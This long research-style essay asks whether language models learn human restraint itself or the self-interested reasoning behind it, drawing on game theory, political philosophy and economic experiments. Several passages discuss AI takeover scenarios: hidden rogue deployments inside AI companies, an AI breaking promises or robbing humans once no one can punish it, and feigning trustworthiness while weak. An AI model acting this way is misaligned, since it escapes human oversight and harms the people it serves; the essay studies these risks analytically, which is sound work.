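# Do language models imitate human restraint or the reasoning that makes restraint pay?

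## The question and the ideas it rests on

Large language models are programs that learn to continue text, much of it human writing. That writing contains many examples of modesty, fairness and deference. People behave in these ways partly because others can punish them and because they need others' cooperation. A model that learns from this writing could learn only the behavior, or it could also learn the reasoning that such behavior serves a person's interests. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart in ordinary settings, but they may lead the model to write different behavior for a character who no longer faces anyone who could resist.

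Suppose a language model has learned from thousands of documents about a government minister. In them, she credits her junior staff for a budget she mostly drafted herself, and when a court strikes down one of her decrees, she withdraws it the same week. A user now asks the model to continue a new story in which the courts have lost their power over her, her rivals have fled, elections have ended for good and the army obeys only her. A clerk brings her an old ruling that orders her to return a confiscated newspaper to its owner, and the model has to write what she does next.

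A *surface imitator* is a predictor that reproduces restrained behavior from cues in the text, without modeling why people act that way. In the documents, when a court ruling appears near this minister's name, an act of compliance nearly always follows, so the surface imitator predicts that she will return the newspaper. A *process imitator* models the beliefs, goals and incentives behind an act and derives the act from them. Its prediction depends on why she obeyed the courts. If she obeyed because she would have lost office by defying them, she no longer faces that risk and will drop the ruling in a drawer. If she obeyed because she thought judges should have the final say, she will still return the newspaper.

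The documents may not show which motive she had, because they all describe a minister who must reckon with courts, rivals and voters, and there both motives lead to the same acts. A process imitator may have to assign a probability to each motive. If it gives 60% to the fear of losing office, it should write the drawer in roughly 60% of its continuations. The new story is an *off-distribution case*, a situation unlike those in the training text, and predicting that text never required telling the two motives apart.

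One continuation is also little evidence of which imitator wrote it. Human writing about absolute rulers is full of tyrants, so a surface imitator that responded to the powerless courts rather than to the minister's name could also write a tyrant, without any model of her reasons. A restrained minister may reflect the model's own default caution rather than either kind of imitation. In *ANIMASK* (2026), researchers turned 40 books and scripts into simulated story worlds and had six language models play the characters. At 3,846 decision points, they compared the character's action with the action the same model produced without the character description. In about three out of four choices, the model's default already fell within what the character would accept, and where the two differed, the model was more cautious.

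### How a language model comes to write a character

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In *predictive training*, also called pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over existing text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of 1.61 and a probability of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.22. Training lowers the average penalty over an enormous number of tokens. To write something new, the program draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

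This penalty does not take motives into account. A model that gives high probability to the words "she withdrew the decree" gets the same low penalty whether it predicted them from a habit of phrasing or by estimating what the minister stood to lose.

A *base model* is a model that has had only predictive training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model must learn a good deal about what lies behind text to predict it accurately. In their simplest example, a model needs the method of long multiplication to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28 correctly. Their example about people is a short story that the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed from an opening. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, unaware that he has been seeking the same job for months. David gives her a lukewarm reference.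 Marks and colleagues hold that completing this story requires working out what Linda and David each believe and want. The multiplication example is more convincing, because office rivalry is a stock plot and a model that had learned many such plots might have produced the lukewarm reference without working out what the characters believe and want.

David and the minister are both *simulated characters*, meaning agents whose words or acts a model is predicting or producing. Many researchers call them personas. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to ascribe goals to such a character, but much riskier to ascribe them to the model. A story in which the minister keeps the newspaper is evidence of how the model represents the minister, but not necessarily of the model's own goals.

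Most people use language models only after *post-training*, which turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. To make an assistant, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and reinforce the replies they prefer. According to the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues named their paper after, the Assistant is itself a simulated character that post-training refines. If so, the Assistant could be in the same predicament as the minister.

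Post-training makes evidence harder to interpret. When an assistant shares money fairly in an experiment, it may be following what it learned from human text, or it may be giving a fair-sounding answer because developers rewarded such answers. A base model's behavior is more direct evidence of what a model learns from prediction alone.

### Restraint and peers

*Restraint* here means taking less, or deferring more, than the situation allows, whatever the motive. A minister who obeys a court shows restraint whether the court is strong or powerless, since she could have defied even a strong one and risked the consequences. Restraint is *strategic* when agents keep it up because it benefits them, given what others can do. It is *intrinsic* when they value it for itself or for others' sake, whether or not they benefit. One person can easily have both kinds, and may be unable to say how much of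 each.

A *sanction* is anything others do in response to an agent's act that leaves the agent worse off, from refusing to trade to outright punishment. A *peer* is another agent, of any rank or talent, that can sanction or resist the agent in question or withhold cooperation it needs. A judge is the minister's peer in this sense, and so is a typist whose work she cannot do without. An agent can lose its peers by becoming too strong for anyone to resist, like the minister. It can also lose them by acting where nobody notices, in which case the others keep their power but have no occasion to use it.

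In *Of Justice*, part of his 1751 *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures who live among human beings but are so weak in body and mind that they could never make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He thought that people would owe these creatures gentle treatment out of humanity but would not be under "any restraint of justice" toward them, because society "supposes a degree of equality", which the creatures lack. Hume was writing mainly about what the strong would owe the weak, rather than how the strong would actually behave. The only checks he names on their behavior are compassion and kindness.

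### Three games

Economists and psychologists study restraint with small games in which they can add or remove the other player's powers. Three of these games recur in research on people and on language models.

In the *dictator game*, one player receives a sum, say ten coins, and decides how many to give to a second player, who must accept the division. A dictator who cares only about money keeps all ten. The recipient cannot reward or punish the dictator within the rules, so a gift must have another motive, such as concern for the recipient or for how the gift will look to the experimenter.

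The *ultimatum game* adds a veto. One player, the proposer, suggests splitting a sum *p* into *x* for the proposer and *y* for the other player, the responder (notation from Güth and Kocher, 2013, *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*). If the responder accepts, they receive these amounts, and otherwise both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this offers one coin. Werner Güth doubted that people would play this way. He planned the first experiment after a 1977 workshop that offered funding for such work. He received 1,000 German marks of that funding and published the experiment with two former students in 1982.

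The two games are natural to compare because they differ mainly in the veto. In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (1994), Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues compared them to test whether a taste for fairness alone explains why proposers make sizable offers. If it does, proposers and dictators should offer about the same, but if proposers are also guarding against rejection, dictators should offer less. Similarly, the minister is close to a proposer while a court can block her decrees, and becomes a dictator in the game's sense once it cannot.

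In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player has power over the other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), police hold two bank robbers in separate cells, and each must choose whether to confess or stay silent. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting. A lone defector gets the best payoff, *T* (temptation). Two cooperators get *R* (reward) each, two defectors get *P* (punishment) each, and a lone cooperator gets *S* (sucker). The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

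When a game is repeated, each player can reward or punish the other's last move, which is impossible in a single round. The *shadow of the future* is the influence that expected later encounters have on a present choice, and under some conditions it is strong enough to make cooperation the more rewarding choice. An experimenter can weaken this influence by announcing that the current round is the last, much as switching from the ultimatum game to the dictator game removes the responder's veto.

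### Why it matters whether good conduct needs equals

People who work on AI safety have a practical reason to care about the minister. In the September 2022 forum post *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, the researcher Cameron Berg proposed that they identify which computations in the human brain produce prosocial behavior and build a refined version of them into advanced AI. Berg observed that many safety schemes keep a human in the loop, which presupposes that something in human minds makes people trustworthy.

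A reader questioned the basis of the proposal, suggesting that human prosocial behavior may look as it does, and stay stable over a lifetime, only because people evolved and still live among many others of roughly equal power. Berg called the question interesting and said he had not given it much thought yet. He thought that, if so, ordinary prosocial behavior would be less stable under large imbalances of power. Another commenter first argued that prosocial behavior is advantageous because people keep one another in check, then decided that this is only part of the explanation, since benevolent rulers do exist, if not reliably. Someone else pointed to how people treat animals other than pets. These are opinions supported by an example or two. According to *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, researchers have only recently begun to study how unequal power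 affects direct reciprocity, the practice of answering help with help and harm with harm.

Berg's post contains an argument on the other side. He wrote that intelligence and values can vary independently, and that among people higher intelligence shows no meaningful correlation with prosocial behavior, so good values should survive in a far more capable mind. But his evidence is about intelligence, and the reader's question was about power. Even brilliant people have to answer to employers, neighbors and courts, so comparing them with less intelligent people reveals little about how either group would behave with nobody to answer to.

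That situation may not be remote for AI systems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for contexts in which an AI could go rogue and succeed, and asks what it would take for the AI to behave safely even then. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) adds that good motivations would have to carry over on the first safety-critical try. Developers cannot safely test a model in a situation where no one can correct it, so they have to infer how it would behave there from how it behaves when people can. That inference is weak if the model's good conduct depended on someone being able to respond.

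Some of these conditions already exist. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. Such agents would lack peers only while they stayed hidden, since people who found them could presumably shut them down. The minister's position is more extreme because nobody can stop her even though everyone can see what she does.

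Whether a language model would keep a character's restraint in that position depends on the answers to three questions. What produces restraint in people, and how much of it depends on what others can do to them? Which part of this does a model learn when it learns to predict what people write? Once the reasons for restraint are gone, what does the model have its characters do, and what does it do itself when it plays the Assistant?

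## Why restraint pays among equals and can stop paying without them

An agent that cares only about its own payoff will still hold back if taking more now reduces its later payoffs enough. How much is enough can be calculated exactly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a very simple setting where the worst either player can do to the other is stop cooperating.

### How likely another round has to be

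Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ. Both players follow *grim trigger*, which means each cooperates until the other defects and then defects in every later round. This is the harshest possible response to defection in this game, so if it doesn't deter a player, no milder response will.

A player who keeps cooperating gets the reward *R* in this round, *R* again with probability δ, *R* a third time with probability δ², and so on. This adds up to

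*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − δ).

A player who defects gets the temptation payoff *T* once. The partner then defects for good, the best answer to constant defection is to defect as well, and every later round pays *P*. The total is

*T* + δ*P* / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is stable when the total from cooperating is at least as large as the total from defecting. Multiplying both by 1 − δ turns this condition into *R* ≥ *T* − δ*T* + δ*P*, and solving for δ gives

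δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. *Hierarchy Entropy Degeneration Explains the Rat Utopia Population Collapse* (2025), a paper about crowded rat colonies, includes the same calculation. If the game continues with probability 0.75, cooperating is worth 12 and defecting 8. With probability 0.25, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting about 5.3. The expected number of rounds is 1 / (1 − δ), so a self-interested player needs to expect at least two rounds for cooperation to be worthwhile.

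A worse punishment lowers the threshold. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) uses a game with the same *T* and *R*, but mutual defection gives each player 0 instead of 1, so a continuation probability of 0.4 is enough.

The sucker's payoff *S* does not appear in the formula because the derivation assumes that each player is sure the other will start by cooperating. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andres, 2023) drops this assumption. A player who thinks the partner may defect from the start risks cooperating alone, and so needs a longer future to make the risk worthwhile. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and even odds that the partner follows grim trigger, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Meeting this threshold does not guarantee cooperation, since two players who both expect defection do best by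 defecting however long the game lasts. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools experiments in which many people defected even when cooperation could have been stable.

The formula also applies when one player becomes stronger than the other. Suppose the stronger player learns to do almost as well alone as with a partner, so its own *P* rises from 1 to 2 and its threshold rises to 2/3. At a *P* of 2.8, the threshold is about 0.91. At 3, the stronger player loses nothing if its partner refuses to cooperate, so only a game certain to continue forever would meet the condition. The weaker player's threshold is still 0.5, but cooperation requires the condition to hold for both players.

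A known last round causes a similar problem. In a ten-round game, a player who defects in the first round gains 2 and then loses 2 in each of the nine rounds left, while a player who defects in the tenth gains 2 and loses nothing. If both players see this, they expect defection in the tenth round whatever happens, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) describes players who avoid this problem because they follow grim trigger with the same probability in every round. Such players cannot choose to defect only in the last round, and they can sustain full cooperation if the total losses from punishment over the whole game outweigh the gain from one defection. A player with a fixed habit of cooperating can therefore do better than one who recalculates each time, provided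 the partner has the habit too.

### A single chance to take more

Some temptations come only once. Let *G* be what an agent gains by taking, *p* the probability that others sanction it, and *L* what the sanction costs. The agent expects to lose *p* × *L*, so if it is self-interested it holds back when

*pL* > *G*.

The economist Gary Becker built a theory of crime on this kind of comparison in 1968. Suppose the minister could gain 100 by seizing a newspaper's printing presses and would lose 300 if the courts and her rivals punished her. If the probability of punishment, *p*, is 0.5, her expected loss from punishment is 150, so she leaves the presses alone. If *p* is 0.2, the expected loss is 60 and she takes them. She is indifferent when *p* is one third. A minister who dreads large losses would hold back even if punishment were somewhat less likely than that, and one who overrates her cunning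 might take the presses even if it were much more likely.

As the minister grows more powerful, both *p* and *L* fall. Fewer people find out what she does or dare to respond, and those who do respond hurt her less. Because the two numbers are multiplied together, a modest loss of power among the people who could respond can change her choice. In the second row below, *p* and *L* have each fallen by only a fifth.

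| The minister's position | *p* | *L* | *pL* | Choice when *G* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong courts and rivals | 0.5 | 300 | 150 | Holds back |
| Weakened courts and rivals | 0.4 | 240 | 96 | Takes |
| Hardly anyone left to resist | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | Takes |

People who could never punish her may still stop working with her, and it helps to count this cost separately. If *V* is the value of the cooperation she would lose and *q* the probability of losing it, she holds back when

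*pL* + *qV* > *G*.

In the last row of the table, suppose that her only competent engineers would emigrate with probability 0.5 if she seized the presses, and that their work is worth 200 to her. Her expected loss is now 5 + 100 = 105, so she leaves the presses alone. But *V* is only what their work adds beyond what she could get without them, so it shrinks when she can replace the engineers or force them to stay.

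The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a special case in which the partner is certain to respond. A player who defects gains *T* − *R* but loses future cooperation worth δ(*R* − *P*) / (1 − δ). Requiring the loss to be at least as large as the gain gives the same threshold for δ.

### The argument from Plato to Gauthier

Plato gives an early version of this argument in *The Ring of Gyges*, a passage from Book II of the *Republic*. A character named Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, then seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon claims that a just man with such a ring would behave like an unjust one. The ring reduces *p* to zero, although the king's guards are as strong as before. Glaucon also says that people agree to be just because they fear being wronged more than they hope to profit from wronging others, and that anyone strong enough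 to do as he pleased would be mad to join the agreement.

Glaucon offers a thought experiment rather than evidence, and the commentary printed with Plato's text notes that the view is neither Plato's nor Socrates'. Plato has Glaucon present it so that Socrates can answer it. Socrates agrees that everyone tries to act in their own interest, but he thinks that wrongdoing damages the wrongdoer's soul. If he is right, taking from others harms the taker even when the ring hides him.

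Thomas Hobbes explained in *Leviathan* (1651) why an ordinary person without a ring can never be quite safe from others. People differ in strength and cleverness, but even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Hobbes thought people accept restraint to preserve themselves, and that they need a visible power over them to hold them to their agreements through fear of punishment.

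In a later chapter, Hobbes bases God's right to rule on irresistible power, and adds that a man with such power would have had no reason not to rule everyone as he saw fit. Hobbes's sovereign comes fairly close to this, since he makes no agreement with his subjects and they have no right to punish him. John Locke objected that people who set up such a ruler are guarding against polecats and foxes by putting themselves at the mercy of a lion.

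Unlike the shepherd's victims, Hume's creatures may know exactly who wronged them, but they are too weak to make anyone feel their resentment. Hume thought that Europeans' great superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to see Native Americans as such creatures, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The inequality that matters to Hume is not simply one of physical force, since he thought that women, whom men in many nations treated as slaves, could usually break up the men's alliance by tact and charm and so win a share of the rights of society.

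In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum objects to theories that make rough equality a condition of justice, because they leave out animals and people with severe disabilities. Her objection is compatible with the prediction that a self-interested agent will stop holding back once nobody can punish it, and that prediction may even make her objection more urgent.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show that a self-interested person has reason to keep agreements even when breaking one would go unpunished. He contrasts *constrained maximizers*, who are disposed to cooperate with people who seem likely to do the same, with *straightforward maximizers*, who defect whenever it benefits them. Others can partly tell the two apart, so constrained maximizers get offers of cooperation that straightforward maximizers don't.

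Whether restraint benefits people depends on how well they read each other. In a version of Gauthier's calculation with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, half the population are constrained maximizers. Two of them recognize each other with probability *m*, and then cooperate for 3 each. A straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one with probability *e*, and then gets 5 while the victim gets 0. In all other meetings both players defect and get 1. Relative to mutual defection, a constrained maximizer gains 2 when it and another recognize each other and loses 1 when fooled, while a straightforward maximizer gains 4 by fooling someone. Constrained maximizers therefore do better on average when 2*m* − *e* > 4*e*, which means they must recognize each other more than two and a half times as often as they are fooled.

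Derek Parfit and others replied that a disposition can be worth having even though the acts it leads to are irrational. Once the other side has done its part and can do nothing more, a self-interested person gains by breaking the agreement, even if being disposed to keep it was useful beforehand. Gauthier held that acting on the disposition is rational too. This dispute matters for the minister because she might have promised to obey the courts while she still needed them. Even if Gauthier is right, he gives her a reason to keep agreements only with people who once had something to offer her. He accepted that animals and some disabled people fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

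### Can the weak act as peers?

Hobbes's plotters are each weaker than their target, but together they are his equal. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm put this kind of alliance at the center of his account of human equality in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999). He argued that people in foraging bands and small tribes do feel the urge to dominate, but that the other members unite against anyone who tries to, in what he called a reverse dominance hierarchy. They begin with criticism and ridicule, and if these fail they may ignore the man's orders, drive him out or kill him.

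Boehm relied on reports by ethnographers, many of whom were studying other things and recorded such episodes only in passing. James Woodburn had earlier put more weight on how these people live. They move often and store little, so anyone can walk away from a bully, and every man owns weapons that could kill the bully in his sleep. The two explanations are broadly compatible. Walking away lowers the value of cooperation to the bully, and hunting weapons make *L* very large even when the person holding them is small.

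Subjects who are weak individually can restrain a ruler only if enough of them might act together. Suppose a ruler has 100 subjects, each able to do her 5 units of harm. If there is a 50% chance that all of them will act together, she expects to lose 250, which is more than enough to deter her from taking something she values at 100. If only ten would ever join in, they can do her at most 50 units of harm, and she can ignore them even if they are certain to act. Each subject would rather let others run the risk, and a ruler who bans meetings or reads everyone's letters can keep the other ninety from joining. She may then no longer have peers, even though each subject is as strong as before.

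The minister's story is incomplete for the same reason. Her army obeys only her, but its soldiers could stop. Hume wrote in his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government* that a sultan might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". No human ruler has ever managed without guards, cooks and clerks, so a person with no peers has probably never existed, and historical tyrants only approximate one. An AI system that controlled its own machines and power supply would not depend on people's opinion in this way, but until then it would need many people to keep it running.

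### Trade, law and an AI that nobody could punish

Some writers on AI risk expect even an AI with alien goals to behave well under the right laws. They imagine an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make paperclips. If it steals steel, the authorities may shut it down, and it will make no more paperclips. If the law lets it own property, it can earn money and buy the steel instead. So theft is a poor way to pursue its goal, even though that goal has nothing to do with human welfare. On this view, most people are honest for much the same reason, and an AI that faced similar incentives would adopt similar habits.

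In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein examines the same hope with a model that political scientists use to explain wars. War destroys resources, so there is usually some division that both sides prefer to fighting. If an AI has a 0.6 probability of winning a war over resources worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting whoever wins, the AI expects 60 − 10 = 50 from war and humans expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful split that gives the AI between 50 and 70 is better for both.

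A shift in power can prevent such a bargain. If the AI will later be able to win with probability 0.99 and lose 0.1 in the fighting, it will then expect 98.9 from war and have no reason to leave humans more than 1.1. Humans who foresee this do better to fight now for an expected 30, although both sides would prefer a lasting promise. Goldstein thinks rapid growth in AI abilities makes this problem especially severe, and suggests capping that growth and giving AI systems a part in democratic institutions. He limits his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power, excluding far stronger systems because they would lose almost nothing in a conflict.

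*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, discusses those stronger systems. It considers a deal in which humans let a young AI grow into a superintelligence in exchange for its promise of a good share of the universe. By the time the AI has to keep its promise, humans can no longer punish it, so it has no practical reason to follow through. The essay compares this to the last round of a repeated game. European powers broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could not resist, and any damage they expected to their reputations did not stop them.

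The historical record is mixed. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions European factions that mostly kept their word and rulers who rewarded foreign supporters generously. The essay attributes such loyalty to a human sense of honor. It argues that a general distaste for cheating evolved more easily than one that switched off whenever cheating was safe. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect AI training to produce the same general distaste. This prediction about what an AI would value could be wrong even if they are right about the incentives.

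On Gauthier's argument, an AI that was visibly disposed to keep its word could win humans' trust while it was still weak. Researchers at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work have studied a formal version of this using FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. They proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even in a single round, but the proof requires each program to read the other's code. If Anyone Builds It argues that humans cannot read an AI well enough to tell what it would do as a superintelligence, so it could win their trust without having the disposition, which would put *e* close to *m* in the calculation above.

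People who rely on trade and law have two further answers. The first is that power also lowers *G*. If humans come to own a tiny share of the world, an AI gains little by robbing them, much as rich countries today gain little by attacking the few remaining hunter-gatherers. This is some comfort, but when *pL* and *qV* are both near zero, even a tiny gain is enough to make robbery worthwhile, and people have destroyed the habitats of many animals without having anything against them. The second answer is that an AI may well do better by trading with humans than by leaving them alone, but it may well do better still by taking what they have.

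The other answer is that a powerful AI would operate among other AIs, full peers that could resist it. Their presence would protect humans only if they had some reason to punish it for harming humans. One suggested reason is that every AI can expect newer systems to overtake it, and so has an interest in a norm against harming the less capable. But AIs with that interest could just as well agree on a norm that protects outdated AIs but not humans.

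## How much human restraint depends on sanctions

The calculations so far describe an agent that cares only about its own payoff. Most people have other motives too, and a process imitator would have to copy those as well. Experimenters have looked for these motives by removing whatever deters selfishness, such as the other player's veto or an onlooker who might disapprove, and measuring how much restraint remains.

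### Without the veto

Across many ultimatum experiments, proposers offer about 40% of the money on average, and responders reject about 16% of offers. Responders often reject offers below 20%, according to *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026).

People give less in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot veto the split. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Christoph Engel found that dictators give away 28.3% on average and that 64% of them give something. This suggests that people would still give about 70% of the typical ultimatum offer without the veto, but the estimate is rough because the two averages come from different experiments with different sums and instructions.

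Forsythe and colleagues ran both the ultimatum and dictator games, which allowed a cleaner comparison. When they paid players real money, offers in the two games differed significantly, so a taste for fairness alone cannot explain ultimatum offers. It may still explain a good part of them, since 79% of dictators with $10 to divide left something for the other player, most often $3, and 20% left half.

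The responder's veto restrains proposers less when the sum is very large. In a 2011 experiment in villages in Northeast India, which Polachek and colleagues took as their human benchmark, 916 people played the ultimatum game for between 20 and 20,000 rupees. The largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. As the sum grew, responders became less willing to reject low offers, and proposers offered a smaller share. The sanction calculation predicts this, because a proposer's possible gain and loss both grow with the sum while rejection becomes less likely. However, the experimenters had worded the instructions to encourage low offers, so the size of the drop may not hold elsewhere.

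Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick got a much starker result in 1995, which Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) describe in *Dictator game giving*. First movers played ten rounds against different partners, each time choosing between an equal split of $4 and a larger share for themselves, which varied from $2.20 to $3.80. In one version, the partner could veto the unequal split, which left both players with nothing. In the other, called the impunity game, a partner who rejected the unequal split lost only their own share. Over the last five rounds, the first mover took the larger share and the partner accepted it in 30% of games with the veto and 100% of games without it.

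Even without the veto, the unequal splits left the partner something, and over ten rounds these amounts came to 25% of all the money, so fairness may not have disappeared as completely as it seems. Bolton and colleagues later found that dictators decide how much to give based on the total for the whole session and care little about spreading it evenly among recipients. A first mover who was content to give away a quarter of the total could therefore take the larger share every time.

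Generosity also depends on what else a dictator is allowed to do. Zhang and Ortmann rechecked Engel's work in 2014 (listed in the replication database FORRT under *Dictator games*) and confirmed most of his results. But Engel had found no significant effect of letting dictators take money from the recipient as well as give it, and they found a substantial one. In a 2007 experiment by John List, the share of dictators who gave anything fell from 71% to 35% once they could also take a dollar. If dictators gave only because they wanted the recipient to have more money, the option to take some should have made little difference. Some may have given to avoid making the meanest choice available, and giving nothing looks less mean when taking is possible.

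### Without an audience

The recipient in an ordinary dictator experiment cannot retaliate, but the experimenter can usually see who gave what. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991) suspected that this explains much of the giving, so they designed a "double-blind" procedure to hide each dictator's choice from the experimenter as well. In each session, fourteen people received plain envelopes. Twelve held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and two held only slips. Each person opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box, removed ten items in any combination, and handed the rest back for a stranger in another room. The returned envelopes all felt equally thick, and a stranger who found only slips could not tell whether the dictator had kept all the money or had never had any.

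Two thirds of the 36 dictators with money left nothing. Only two left half, and one left $9. These figures imply an average gift of about $1, or 10%. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people's apparent concern for others is mainly a response to what they expect others to think or do.

Their own results give some reason to doubt this. In another treatment, dictators earned their role by doing well in a quiz and then played as sellers naming a price. They gave almost as little as the double-blind dictators, although the experimenter could see their choices. Feeling entitled to the money may therefore matter about as much as being unobserved. Bolton and colleagues tested directly whether observation affects giving and found no evidence that it does. They attributed the differences between experiments to the written instructions. A later survey estimated that double-blind procedures cut giving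 by about half, but it based that figure on Hoffman's experiments.

In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) started from the observation that people with complete control and anonymity still share money about 40% of the time. They had the "dictators", who decide how to split the money, earn it first by answering exam questions. When these dictators were also anonymous, about 95% kept everything. Many people think it is fair to keep what they have earned, so a dictator could keep all the money and still care about fairness. The result therefore doesn't prove that people share only when someone is watching.

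People generally give and cooperate more when they are easier to identify. When Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy told players each other's family names, the average gift in the dictator game rose from 18% to 27%. Offers in the ultimatum game didn't change, perhaps because proposers already had a reason to be generous when responders could reject their offers. Outside the laboratory, Erez Yoeli and colleagues invited Californians in 2013 to join a program that helps prevent blackouts. About three times as many people joined when the sign-up sheet in their building showed their names as when it showed only code numbers.

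People also behave differently when they can avoid finding out whom they are hurting. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, dictators chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for the other person, and $5 for each. About 74% chose the equal split. In a second version, dictators saw only their own payoffs. They knew that the $6 option was equally likely to leave the other person with $1 or $5, and they could click a button to find out which for free. Of 32 dictators, 44% never clicked. Among those whose payoffs matched the first version, only 38% chose the equal split.

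The groups were small, but the result has held up fairly well. A 2023 meta-analysis found that about 40% of people avoid such information when they can, and that the chance to avoid it lowers generous choices by about 16 percentage points. Fear of sanctions cannot explain the difference, because the recipients could not punish anyone in either version. More likely, many people dislike knowingly treating someone unfairly, and this dislike is weaker when they can avoid knowing.

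### Groups and leaders

In a *public goods game*, members of a group decide how much to pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. In the version that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter used in 2000, four people had 20 tokens each, and every token in the fund paid 0.4 tokens to each member. If all four paid in everything, each ended with 32 tokens. If one person paid in nothing and the other three paid in everything, that person ended with 44 and the others with 24 each.

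In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups that stayed together for ten rounds started out fairly cooperative, but by the last round about half the people paid nothing into the shared pool. When the same people could spend some of their money to reduce the earnings of others in their group, more than 80% paid in everything in the last round. Punishment also raised contributions when the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, even though people who punished a stranger could not expect to benefit from the stranger's better behavior later.

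Contributions can fall without punishment even if people had not been cooperating out of fear. In a 2001 experiment by Fehr, Gächter and Urs Fischbacher, about half the participants were willing to contribute more if others did, while about 30% contributed nothing whatever the others did. When such people play together, the free riders discourage the rest, who may stop contributing because others are not doing their share, even though nobody could have punished them for stopping. Punishment also does not always raise contributions much. In a 2008 comparison of 16 cities, people in some places also punished generous contributors, and contributions there hardly rose.

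Few experiments have tested what people do as they gain power over others. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues ran two in 2015, in which leaders decided how much they and their followers would earn. Leaders could earn more by choosing an option that reduced the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders with more followers or more freedom of choice were more likely to choose such an option. In the second, with 240, leaders who had scored higher on honesty took less at first, but power still led them to take more over time.

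Followers could not punish the leader in any version that Bendahan and colleagues tested, so the versions differed only in how much power the leader had. The results suggest that a person's restraint can weaken as her power grows, even if she was already safe from punishment. The sanction calculation does not account for this unless she also stands to gain more.

### Habits learned where cooperation pays

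Generosity usually benefits people in daily life because they meet the same neighbors and colleagues repeatedly. Some people may then be generous to an anonymous stranger in a laboratory out of habit, without reconsidering whether it benefits them there. Peysakhovich and Rand tested this idea in *Habits of Virtue* (2016) by creating such habits in participants.

Ninety-six people, each assigned to one of two environments, played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. The environments differed in their payoffs and in how likely another round was. The threshold in the table comes from the formula for δ in the previous section.

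| | Cooperative environment | Uncooperative environment |
|---|---|---|
| *T*, *R*, *P*, *S* | 5, 4, 1, 0 | 6, 4, 1, 0 |
| Probability of another round | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Threshold for stable cooperation | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Average gift in a later dictator game | 22.7% | 9.5% |

As expected, most people in the first environment learned to cooperate and most in the second learned to defect. Everyone then played several one-shot games, including a dictator game. Those from the cooperative environment gave more than twice as much, although neither group had anything to gain by giving. Peysakhovich and Rand had adjusted the starting sums so that the cooperative group had slightly less money by then, so greater wealth does not explain why it gave more.

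The players may have been responding to what they had learned about the other people in the room. To check this, Peysakhovich and Rand ran a similar experiment online with 237 Americans, whose gifts went to people who had not played the earlier games. The average gift was 27.4% after the cooperative games and 16.5% after the uncooperative ones. Neither experiment had a group that skipped the repeated games, so it is unclear how much cooperation made people kinder and how much defection made them meaner.

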